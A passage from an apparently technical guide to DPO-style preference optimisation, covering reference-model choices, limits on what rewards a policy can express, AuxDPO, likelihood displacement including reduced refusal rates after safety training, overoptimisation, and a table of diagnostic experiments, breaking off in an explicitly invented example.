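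Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of a single reference matters little and that the reference acts mainly as a check on grammar and coherence. However, they measured how often the policy ranked held-out pairs correctly, which doesn't measure whether its output is coherent. The test is also limited by its 5,000 training pairs and small policy, but it still gives no reason to use six extra models.

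### Training without a reference

Deleting the reference from the DPO loss leaves −log σ( β log π(y⁺|x) − β log π(y⁻|x) ). This is the DPO loss for a reference that gives every response the same probability. Its optimum is proportional to exp(r/β), so the ratio in the example becomes 11, regardless of where it started. Nothing in the objective favours fluent text over gibberish that no rater saw. The policy stays fluent only because it starts from a good model and doesn't train for long.

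Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) divides each log-probability by the length of the response and requires the preferred one to lead by γ:

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens. This can demand a very large ratio. For two responses of 200 tokens, with β = 2.5 and γ = 1.2, the preferred one leads by γ only when the log ratio reaches 96. In the running example, DPO at β = 0.1 asks for a shift of 11. No penalty holds the policy near its starting point, so the learning rate and the number of steps have to limit how far it moves. Pan and colleagues warn that SimPO carries a greater risk of making the model forget what it knew.

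In experiments by Pan and colleagues, SimPO beat DPO on both base models, scoring 13.1 to 10.5 and 34.7 to 24.8. It was slightly behind on the instruct models, scoring 33.8 to 36.3 and 51.7 to 52.2. The base models learned from public responses written by other models, and the instruct models learned from their own. The paired responses also differed more in length in the public data, on average by 47% of the longer response, compared with 30% and 22% in the instruct models' data. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest that dividing by length explains SimPO's advantage on the public data. The results also fit the view that a reference model helps most when it wrote the pairs. Running DPO with length normalisation on the same data would show which explanation is right.

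Other methods drop the reference model but add a different restraint. ORPO combines a preference term with supervised fine-tuning on good responses, which keeps the text fluent. SLiC-HF also includes a fine-tuning term. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, ORPO scored 17.3% on length-corrected AlpacaEval and SLiC-HF scored 15.1%, well below DPO's 25.1% and SimPO's 25.9%.

### When each choice makes sense

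The table shows the exact optimum under each choice for the running example, where the reward gap is 1.1 and the original reference ratio is −15.

| Choice | Final log ratio |
|---|---|
| Fixed reference, β = 0.1 | −4 |
| Fixed reference, β = 0.05 | 7 |
| Two rounds at β = 0.1, with a full reset between them | 7 |
| Two rounds at β = 0.1, with the reference moved halfway | 1.5 |
| Second pass with a trained guide, both at β = 0.1 | 7 |
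| Two references with ratios of −15 and 5, β = 0.1 | 6 |
| DPO loss with no reference, β = 0.1 | 11 |

A fixed reference is the best choice when the supervised fine-tuned model wrote the pairs, or could plausibly have written them. It also needs the least compute and memory, since a team can calculate the reference's log-probabilities once, store them, and unload the model. Before training, it makes sense to check the distribution of δ_ref, both in total and per token. If δ_ref is strongly negative only in total, the preferred responses are probably just longer. If it is also negative per token, the model assigns low probability to the preferred text itself. Sampling new pairs from the model, or first fine-tuning it on the preferred responses, then addresses the cause more directly than a new loss would.

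With a fixed dataset, a team that wants the policy to move further should try lowering β before resetting the reference model. Resetting is more useful when each round brings new comparisons, because the team can check the policy between rounds and stop if necessary. It should track the KL divergence from the original model, not just from the latest reference, and consider the number of rounds when choosing β. Updating the reference gradually is a reasonable compromise if full resets make later rounds worse.

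Pre-DPO suits a team that has the resources to train twice and has already tuned β finely. Current evidence gives little reason to use several references. Dropping the reference makes most sense when memory is limited, or when the pairs come from other models and differ greatly in length. A team that drops it needs to test for lost abilities at frequent checkpoints, because the loss no longer contains anything that protects them.

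## Checking whether the model can express the reward

The model's size and how many of its parameters can change during training limit which rewards DPO can learn, because DPO stores its reward in the policy's probabilities. If no setting of those parameters produces the right probabilities, DPO learns a different reward, which depends on the pairs people compared.

### A separate entry for every response

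The formula for the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results to sum to one. To match this formula for every possible reward, a policy must be able to raise the probability of one response while leaving the ratios among all the others unchanged. A table with one entry for every prompt and response can do this. *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (Gopalan, 2025) describes such a table as an ideal model that can "wiggle each output probability independently".

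A neural network can't set the reward for every response independently, because its responses share parameters. Adding parameters weakens this dependence but can't remove it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, while a model with a trillion parameters has only 10¹² numbers to adjust. The model can therefore express only a tiny fraction of all possible rewards.

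This matters more the farther the true reward lies from that surface. People's preferences presumably follow patterns that a good language model already represents, so the distance could be small.

### Fitting the training pairs is not enough

A preference dataset might have 60,000 pairs, or 120,000 responses, which is a tiny fraction of all possible responses. A model with eight billion parameters can probably adjust the probability of each of those 120,000 almost separately. A low training loss therefore shows that the model can express the right reward differences on the training pairs, but doesn't show that it can do so on other responses.

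In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. DPO's implicit reward ranked the original responses perfectly, even on new prompts, but ranked only 2% of paraphrased pairs correctly. They also trained explicit reward models, the kind that RLHF uses, which ranked every paraphrased pair correctly.

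A score of 2% is far worse than guessing. Razin and colleagues attribute it to the way DPO changes the probabilities of individual tokens. When training makes one opening word more likely, other words in that position become less likely, so a paraphrase that starts differently can lose reward even though it means the same thing.

The model failed to learn the right reward here, but it may still have been able to express it. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new networks, although the model generated no correct routes. A policy can therefore have an accurate implicit reward even when it can't generate correct answers.

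For the same reason, comparing DPO with a separate reward model on held-out pairs doesn't clearly test whether the model can express the reward. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, starting from six models with one to eight billion parameters. On the UltraFeedback test set, the explicit rewards were 75.2% accurate and the implicit ones 64.6%. On maths and code, the explicit rewards were 62.1% accurate and the implicit ones 72.0%. Both kinds used the same underlying networks, so these differences probably reflect how training generalises.

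An earlier comparison found a smaller gap. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found that DPO's implicit reward was about as accurate as an explicit reward model on data like the training set. On other data, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

### DPO as a projection

Gopalan and colleagues set these questions of generalisation aside. They assume unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and an optimiser that always finds the lowest loss. Any remaining failure must therefore come from the policy class.

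Let p be the true preference rate for a pair and p_θ the rate that the policy's implicit rewards predict. The expected loss on the pair is KL( p ‖ p_θ ) plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy. DPO therefore minimises

Σ n · KL( p ‖ p_θ )

where the sum runs over all pairs and n is the number of times raters compared each one. If the reward is not realisable, the minimum is the expressible reward with the smallest weighted error, which Gopalan and colleagues call a projection of the true reward. The more often raters compare a pair, the more closely the projection fits it.

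### Three responses and one parameter

Their example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely and the expected reward is 1.

B is the best response, so θ should fall. The expected reward is 1.07 at θ = −0.2 and 0.94 at θ = 0.2.

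Up to a shared constant, the implicit rewards are βθ for A, −βθ for B and 0 for C. Each pair requires a different value of θ:

- A beats C by 1, which requires βθ = 1.
- B beats A by 1, which requires βθ = −0.5.
- B beats C by 2, which requires βθ = −2.

No value satisfies all three, so the result depends on which pairs raters compare most. The table shows the exact optimum at β = 5. The last column is the expected reward minus the KL penalty, which is what RLHF maximises.

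| Comparisons | θ | Probability of B | Expected reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Almost all A–C | 0.20 | 27% | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| A–C ten times as common as each other pair | 0.08 | 31% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| All pairs equally common | −0.09 | 36% | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Almost all A–B | −0.10 | 37% | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Almost all B–C | −0.40 | 47% | 1.16 | 0.90 |
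| RLHF with the true reward | −0.11 | 37% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

When A–C comparisons dominate, DPO makes the best response less likely and lowers the expected reward, even with infinitely many honestly labelled comparisons. It also favours A over B, although raters prefer B to A 73% of the time. When B–C comparisons dominate, the expected reward rises, but the policy moves so far from the reference that it scores worse on the RLHF objective than the untrained model.

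The reference gives each response a probability of one third, so the coverage ratio can't exceed 3 and poor coverage isn't the cause. The guarantee from Song and colleagues doesn't apply, because it assumes that DPO's implicit reward is close to the true one, and this policy can't express such a reward.

Gopalan and colleagues ran a simulation with 50 A–C comparisons and five of each other pair. DPO ended at θ = 0.40 with an expected reward of 0.895. These figures match a β of 1. IPO and DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalises drops in the preferred response's probability, also lowered the reward, to 0.969. With equal numbers of each pair, DPO raised the reward to 1.17. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), which analyses when RLHF does better than DPO under limited capacity, gives a similar example in which DPO leaves the starting policy unchanged.

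### What RLHF does differently

RLHF learns the reward in a separate network, then searches the policies the model can express for the one with the highest expected reward minus KL penalty. If the learned reward is accurate, that policy's expected reward can't be lower than the starting policy's, because the penalty is zero for the starting policy and never negative for any other.

To see where RLHF ends up, Gopalan and colleagues study the case of large β, which keeps the optimum near the reference. A small change in the parameters then changes the expected reward linearly and the KL divergence quadratically. The best parameters are approximately

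θ_opt = θ_ref + (1/β) · F⁻¹ · g

Here g is the gradient of the expected reward at the reference, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy's probabilities change as each parameter changes. (If F has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse takes the inverse's place.) This is a natural gradient step, which measures distance by changes in the policy's probabilities rather than in its parameters.

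In the example, a slight increase in θ moves probability from B to A and leaves C at one third. So g = (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3 and F = 2/3, which makes θ_opt = −0.5/β. At β = 5 this gives −0.10, close to the exact value of −0.11.

C's reward has no effect on this step, because the policy can't make C more or less likely by a small change in θ. Adding the same amount to the rewards of A and B has no effect either. In general, RLHF's step stays the same if we change the reward by any δ for which

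E[ δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0

with responses drawn from the reference model. DPO doesn't ignore these changes. An A–C comparison tells it that A is better than C, and since θ is the only number it can adjust, it raises θ and takes probability away from B.

RLHF's advantage depends on an accurate reward model. If the reward model could only express rewards of the form (u, −u, 0), it would make the same projection as DPO, and RLHF would end at the same θ. Real reward models share parameters across responses, so they too can only approximate most rewards.

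### Pairs sampled from the reference

DPO can come much closer to RLHF if both responses in each pair are sampled independently from the reference. When preferences are close to 50/50, KL( p ‖ p_θ ) is roughly one eighth of the squared error in the log-odds. Minimising the average of these squared errors over such pairs gives exactly the natural gradient step above. Near the reference, DPO and RLHF therefore give roughly the same result, even when the reward is not realisable.

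Equal counts of each pair worked well in the example because the uniform reference produces all pairs equally often, but they can fail with other references. Suppose training starts from a reference with θ = 2, which writes A 87% of the time, C 12% and B 2%. Raising θ from there takes probability mostly from C, so it improves the expected reward. At β = 1, training on equal counts lowers θ to 1.57 and the expected reward from 0.90 to 0.87. Training on pairs sampled from the reference, which are mostly A–C, raises θ to 2.43 and the expected reward to 0.93.

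This is another reason to have the reference model write the pairs. The argument is weaker when preferences are strong, or when a small β lets the policy move far from the reference model.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, for data with any mix of pairs. It gives each response in the dataset an extra variable δ and adds δ(y⁺) − δ(y⁻) to the margin. These variables account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. AuxDPO restricts them to reward changes that don't affect the result of RLHF, so that they don't account for the whole reward.

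In the example, this means A and B must have the same δ. Setting βθ = −0.5 and δ = (1.5, 1.5, 0) gives totals of 1, 2 and 0, which are the true rewards. These totals fit every pair, so how often each pair appears in the data no longer affects the result. In the simulation, AuxDPO reached θ = −0.50 and an expected reward of 1.20 with both mixes of pairs.

The proof that AuxDPO finds the RLHF policy only applies when β is large. At β = 1, the exact RLHF optimum is close to θ = −1, with an expected reward of 1.42, so AuxDPO moves in the right direction but only about half as far as it should. DPO's policy also depends on the pair counts when β is small. At β = 0.1, a dataset of A–C comparisons produces a policy that almost always answers A, while equal counts produce one that almost always answers B.

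AuxDPO can't enforce the restriction on δ exactly, because a real model has too many possible responses. Instead, it averages δ · ∇ log π_ref over the responses in the dataset, or in a batch for large models, and penalises the squared length of this average. If the model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, the gradients are almost certainly linearly independent, so only δ = 0 makes the average exactly zero. Gopalan and colleagues therefore add a term that keeps δ away from zero, which means the restriction holds only approximately.

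In a large model, AuxDPO may therefore work much like the noise term in DPO-COV, which gives each pair its own offset and so reduces the influence of labels the model can't fit. Running AuxDPO without the penalty on δ would show how much the restriction contributes.

AuxDPO also needs more memory. For an eight-billion-parameter model, it used about 82 GiB on most of the eight GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

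### What the experiments measured

Gopalan and colleagues compared the methods on three models and two benchmarks. RewardBench 2 provides better and worse responses to about 1,870 prompts. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 exam questions with ten options each, and they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. They trained each model on either 80% of the benchmark or UltraFeedback, then measured how often it gave the better response a higher probability. The table shows the percentage change from the starting model's accuracy.

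| Model | Benchmark | DPO, same data | AuxDPO, same data | DPO, UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
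| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in every comparison. IPO beat both in one of them, gaining 14.6% for Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback. These scores come from comparing raw probabilities, which also depend on the reference model's original ranking, and they don't measure the quality of what the model writes. In another test, Llama 3.1 8B generated its own answers to MMLU-Pro. Its accuracy was 25.4% before training. After training on UltraFeedback, it was 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro, it was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

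The results are encouraging for AuxDPO, but they don't establish why it works. The theory predicts that DPO is sensitive to the mix of preference pairs, and the language-model experiments didn't vary that mix. On RewardBench 2, the largest gains came from models trained on different data, where performance depends on generalisation, which the theory barely covers.

Gopalan and colleagues ran a more relevant experiment, in which they trained the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the layers, with 20 random seeds for each setting. Accuracy generally rose with the share of layers trained, but the gains were smaller beyond 75%. AuxDPO's advantage was large when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter (a few added parameters in a frozen model). Limited expressiveness would produce this pattern, but so might other effects of training fewer parameters, such as slower optimisation.

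### Is the gap small in large models?

There is a good case that the capacity error is small, because Wills and colleagues prove that a large enough network can make it as small as we like. This fits with the counting argument above, since a network can come very close to a reward without matching it exactly. But the theorem keeps the reward fixed while the network grows, so we can't use it to work out how close a particular model gets.

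If a large model can also fit every training pair, the pair counts no longer affect the lowest loss. The outcome then depends on how the model extrapolates to other responses, as in the paraphrase experiment. But real runs may not fit every pair. Most teams make only one or a few passes through the data at a low learning rate, and many train only an adapter, so they can reach only a small part of the policies the network could express.

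Direct measurements are lacking, partly because nobody knows the true reward behind human choices. The closest evidence comes from imitation learning. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with reinforcement learning, then trained a copy of the original model to imitate it. The copy had the same architecture, so it could express the target policy. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the trained model's answers was enough for the copy to match its performance on number puzzles and maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they also used answers from the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the model trained on them fell well short of DeepSeek's performance.

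This suggests that expressiveness can matter at the sizes tested (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). But answers from a different model are also less like the student's own, which could make them harder to learn for reasons other than expressiveness. The experiment also required the student to copy a whole policy, which is harder than learning which responses people prefer.

### A test with a known reward

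A team can measure the gap for DPO by replacing human preferences with a reward it knows:

1. Sample at least four responses to each prompt from the reference model and score them with an existing reward model. Label each pair with the Bradley-Terry probability σ(score difference), and use this probability in the loss instead of a single choice. Cycles and labelling mistakes then can't affect the result.
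2. Build two training sets with the same prompts and the same number of pairs, but different mixes. One could mostly compare the best response with the worst, and the other could mostly compare responses with similar scores.
3. Train on each set with several random seeds, and compare how the implicit rewards rank the same held-out pairs.
4. Repeat with different numbers of trainable parameters, such as a small adapter, a quarter of the layers and the whole model.
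5. Repeat with a reward that the model can certainly express. Following the design of Zhang and colleagues, train a copy of the reference in any way, and use β times the log of its probability divided by the reference's as the reward.

If the rankings differ more between the two mixes than between seeds, the model may be unable to express the reward. This explanation is more likely if the difference shrinks as more parameters become trainable and nearly disappears in the fifth step. If the difference is just as large in the fifth step, the likely cause is too little data or incomplete training.

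If the reward is known, you can also calculate the excess loss, which is the average of KL( p ‖ p_θ ) over held-out pairs. Wills and colleagues show that the policy's accuracy is at most √(2 × excess loss) below that of the best possible predictor. Accuracy here means how often training shifts the probability ratio towards the response that an individual label marks as preferred, so even the best predictor scores below 100% when labels for the same pair differ. With an excess loss of 0.005, the policy's accuracy is therefore at most 10 percentage points below the best possible.

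If the test finds a gap, the simplest thing to try is training more of the model's parameters. Sampling response pairs from the reference model should also help, for the reason given above. If the dataset is fixed and there is enough memory, AuxDPO is worth testing, preferably alongside a version without the penalty on δ.

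## Reading a training run for signs of a failed assumption

The tests so far need extra labels or separate experiments, but an ordinary training run also provides evidence about which assumption has failed. The loss and the margin are easy to record but provide little information about the text the policy will write, so a team should record all six quantities in this table at several checkpoints within each pass through the data.

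| Quantity | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on training and held-out pairs | Whether the margins fit the labels, and whether the network is memorising them | Whether the generated text is improving |
| Average margin | How far the two responses have moved apart | Which of them moved |
| Change in log-probability from the reference, separately for preferred and rejected responses | Whether preferred responses have become less likely | Where the lost probability went |
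| KL divergence from the reference on fresh samples | How far the policy's own writing has moved | Whether the move is an improvement |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Whether what the policy learned applies to similar pairs | Whether it applies to what the policy now writes |
| Judged quality of fresh samples | Whether the text is better by the judge's standards | Why it changed, or whether the judge is biased |

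Estimating the KL divergence requires fresh samples from the current policy, ideally on the same prompts each time. Using the dataset's responses instead measures a different quantity, because the policy may no longer produce similar responses.

Training can progress slowly even when DPO's assumptions hold. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by the gap between the two responses' ratings. With the smallest gaps, the loss fell more slowly, margins and accuracy stayed lower, and chat scores were worst. Under Bradley-Terry, two nearly equal responses should have a margin near zero, so small margins are correct for such pairs.

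### Two kinds of accuracy

Held-out accuracy usually means the share of pairs with a positive margin, the measure Wills and colleagues use. It starts at 50% because every margin is zero at first and a tie counts as half.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected response −100, and that training changes these to −130 and −125. At β = 0.1 the margin is 1.5, so the pair counts as correct. But both responses have become less likely, and the policy still gives the rejected response about 148 times the probability of the preferred one. Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for the set of policies that improve on the reference model's ranking without correcting it.

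A second accuracy measures the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, so it shows whether the policy still ranks some pairs wrongly. Neither accuracy shows whether both responses have become less likely, so the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses need separate plots.

### How a preferred response loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so it allows likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less likely during training. The displacement itself is caused by shared parameters. If every response had its own adjustable logit, a training step on a single pair would always make the preferred response more likely.

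Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trace it to the network's last layer. The network turns the prompt into a vector h, each token z has its own vector W_z, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. For responses of one token each, the log ratio of y⁺ to y⁻ is the inner product of h with W₊ − W₋. Training therefore moves h in the direction W₊ − W₋, which changes the logit of every token z by an amount proportional to

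⟨ W_z , W₊ − W₋ ⟩

A token can gain a lot of probability from this even if it never appears in the data. Suppose each token's vector has two coordinates, one for how negative the word is and one for how emphatic it is. "No" is (1, 0), "Never" is (1.5, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h in the direction (−0.5, −1). Because "Never" is more negative than "No", this direction points away from negation and towards "Yes".

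A move of four times that length changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −2, −7 and +2. If their probabilities were 85%, 5% and 10%, they become 13%, less than 0.01% and 87%. The log ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen by 5, so the loss has fallen, but the model now says "Yes". (Razin and colleagues also let the token vectors change during training, which this example leaves out.)

Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models trained on a single prompt. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 85% to 1% at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but the probability of variants such as "yes" rose. They call the first displacement catastrophic and the second benign.

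For longer responses, they derive a similarity score called CHES. Let H⁺ be the sum of the network's hidden vectors over the positions in the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

CHES = ⟨ H⁺ , H⁻ ⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

The score can be computed in one pass through the data before training, and it predicts how much probability the preferred responses will lose. Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. Preferred responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones.

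Pal and colleagues had suggested in *Smaug* (2024) that displacement has a simpler cause, pairs whose texts differ by only a few tokens. In tests by Razin and colleagues, however, ranking pairs by edit distance did not predict displacement. Nearly identical texts may still cause it, but wording alone seems a poor guide to which pairs the network treats as similar.

### When training to refuse makes a model comply

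In safety training, DPO can make a model refuse unsafe prompts less often even when the preference data favours refusals. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and ran DPO. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

Both models already refused most of these prompts, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of pairs. Training against one refusal also made similar refusals less likely, much as training against "Never" made "No" less likely.

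Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Keeping more than 15% of the pairs made refusal rates fall again. A team that starts from a fairly safe model should therefore measure refusals directly, because the loss and margin would have looked healthy in this experiment.

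### Where the lost probability goes

A response's probability may fall because of very few of its tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO. Most tokens' log-probabilities had changed by less than 2.5, but the largest fall within a response was typically about 10. A fall of 10 in one token's log-probability divides the whole response's probability by about 22,000. The policy can therefore be very unlikely to write that exact text but still likely to write something close to it. This helps explain how quality can improve while preferred responses lose probability.

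Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured which responses gained and lost probability in a much smaller model, Pythia-410M. Preferred responses lost 11.9 in log-probability, rejected ones lost 26.4, and unrelated ones lost 27.6. The outputs that were already most likely under the model gained 5.9.

The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, helps explain this concentration. When a step pushes down a rejected token, it lowers that token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability, so the most likely of them gains most. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise finds that a DPO step can move probability to outputs outside the pair, particularly those that were already likely.

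### When a falling probability is harmless

Even a perfect RLHF run can make preferred responses less likely. The optimal policy lowers the probability of any response whose reward is below β log Z(x). Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference, their rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and β is 1. Raters prefer the second to the first 73% of the time, but the optimal policy cuts the second's probability from 33% to 11% because the third has a much higher reward. If a dataset compares two mediocre responses, both should become less likely.

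*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason why the average log ratio of preferred responses can fall during training. Many teams first fine-tune the reference on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble samples from it. For true samples from the reference, the average log ratio equals −KL( π_ref ‖ π ), which is zero at the start and negative once the policy differs from the reference, so some decline is necessary if the policy learns anything. In the paper's experiments, quality first rose as this average fell, then declined as it fell further.

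It also matters whether the decline is from the starting point or only from a later peak. *ACPO* (2026) describes displacement in a model that works with images. The preferred responses' implicit reward rose briefly and then fell to about +2, so they were still more likely than under the reference. A fall is a reason to read samples and check their quality, but not to stop the run.

### DPO-Positive and later repairs

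Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP), which subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference:

βλ · max( 0, log( π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_θ(y⁺|x) ) )

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-probability of the preferred response has fallen by 10 and that of the rejected response by 30. The DPO margin is 2, which gives a gradient weight of 0.12. With λ = 5, DPOP's penalty lowers the margin to −3 and raises the weight to 0.95, so training pushes the preferred response's probability back up strongly. But a large enough fall in the rejected response's log-probability can still outweigh the penalty, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that DPOP shares DPO's underlying problem.

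Im and colleagues compared DPOP with three alternatives. One adds a fine-tuning term on the preferred responses. Another, their own N-DPO, averages log-probabilities over tokens, uses those averages to calculate the pair's total probability, and penalises any change in that total. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval scores.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
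| Starting model | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 | 21.7 | 9.0 |
| DPO with fine-tuning term | 20.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| DPOP | 18.2 | 15.9 | 4.4 |
| N-DPO | 25.5 | 25.0 | 9.9 |

DPOP scored no higher than the starting model on any of the three. But it raised the average score on seven tests of general knowledge and reasoning by about one point, while DPO lowered it by 1.6 to 3.3 points. DPOP seems to have prevented most of the useful change along with the displacement. The fine-tuning term did worst on Llama, perhaps because it trained a good model to imitate weaker models' answers.

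N-DPO had the best chat scores, but its justification is weak. Im and colleagues argue that the pair's total probability should stay constant because the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1. But they add up to 1 under any language model, whatever the pair's total is, and the RLHF optimum often changes that total, as the example with three rewards shows. N-DPO's penalty is better thought of as a useful restraint than as a correction to the derivation.

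Mouiche and Bahi instead reduce the push against a rejected response once its typical token probability falls below about 0.1. Preferred responses then gained 1.2 in log-probability instead of losing 11.9, and unrelated ones lost only 1.4. IPO also limited the loss for preferred responses, to 1.0. Extra fine-tuning before DPO did not help. These figures come from a very small model.

### Quality peaks before the loss does

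In RLHF, overoptimisation means the reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the text stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and training a second reward model on its labels.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov and colleagues found a pattern similar to reward-model over-optimisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, each at seven values of β. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's human summaries. As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. In runs with a weak KL constraint, the win rate usually peaked within the first 25% of a single pass through the data.

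A formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the results well. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b as constants fitted to the data, quality follows

d · ( a − b log d )

which peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape is uncertain. The smallest model reached the highest divergences and deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

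Neither the loss nor the held-out accuracy showed where the win rate peaked. Accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the win rate for DPO and SLiC-HF. It was weakly correlated for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in a newer model. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with a β of 0.01. Its win rate against the starting model was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% lost more in every later pass.

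Pipano and colleagues propose an alternative, SquaredPO, which strengthens the restraint on a response as its probability falls. Its win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%, so it prevented the damage but barely improved on the starting model. They used settings chosen for DPO, and tuning them for SquaredPO might improve the result.

There is no particular KL value at which to stop training. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tested several settings of a method that reweights the training pairs, and the setting with the highest win rate, about 92%, also had the highest KL divergence. Finding the peak win rate requires judging samples during training, starting well before the end of the first pass through the data.

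### From symptom to cause

Displacement alone doesn't show which assumption failed. In the one-parameter example from Gopalan and colleagues, the best response lost probability even with unlimited correct labels and good coverage. Most other symptoms also have several possible causes, so the next step is an experiment whose result depends on the cause.

| Symptom | Possible causes | Experiment that separates them |
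|---|---|---|
| Training loss falls but held-out loss rises | Wrong labels that the network has memorised, or too many passes over too few pairs | Relabel the same pairs more carefully and retrain. Separately, add new pairs with ordinary labels |
| Held-out loss stops falling early | Close pairs, noisy labels, cyclic preferences, or a network that can't express the reward | Collect repeated labels on sets of three responses, then train more of the parameters |
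| Held-out accuracy rises but judged quality falls | Poor coverage, or a bias shared by the training and held-out labels | Measure accuracy on fresh pairs from the current policy. Ask careful raters to relabel some held-out pairs |
| Preferred responses lose probability and judged quality falls | Pairs that the network treats as similar, or poor coverage | Retrain without the pairs that have the highest CHES scores. Separately, retrain with fresh on-policy pairs |
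| Margins are positive but the worse response stays more likely | A reference that strongly favours it, or a longer preferred response | Compare the reference's log-probabilities in total and per token, then try a lower β |
| The policy's favourite changes with the mix of pairs | Cyclic preferences, a limited network, or chance | Repeat with several random seeds, then collect repeated labels on sets of three responses |

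Fresh on-policy pairs should help if the problem is poor coverage, and relabelling should help if the labels are noisy. Neither removes a true cycle in the preferences, because accurate labels on new responses will contain it too. Each experiment also needs a control with the same number of labels, since almost any additional data may help a little.

### An invented diagnosis

The figures in this example are invented. A team trains a model for one pass on 40,000 public pairs with β = 0.1 and records the following on held-out prompts.

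| Share of the pass completed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
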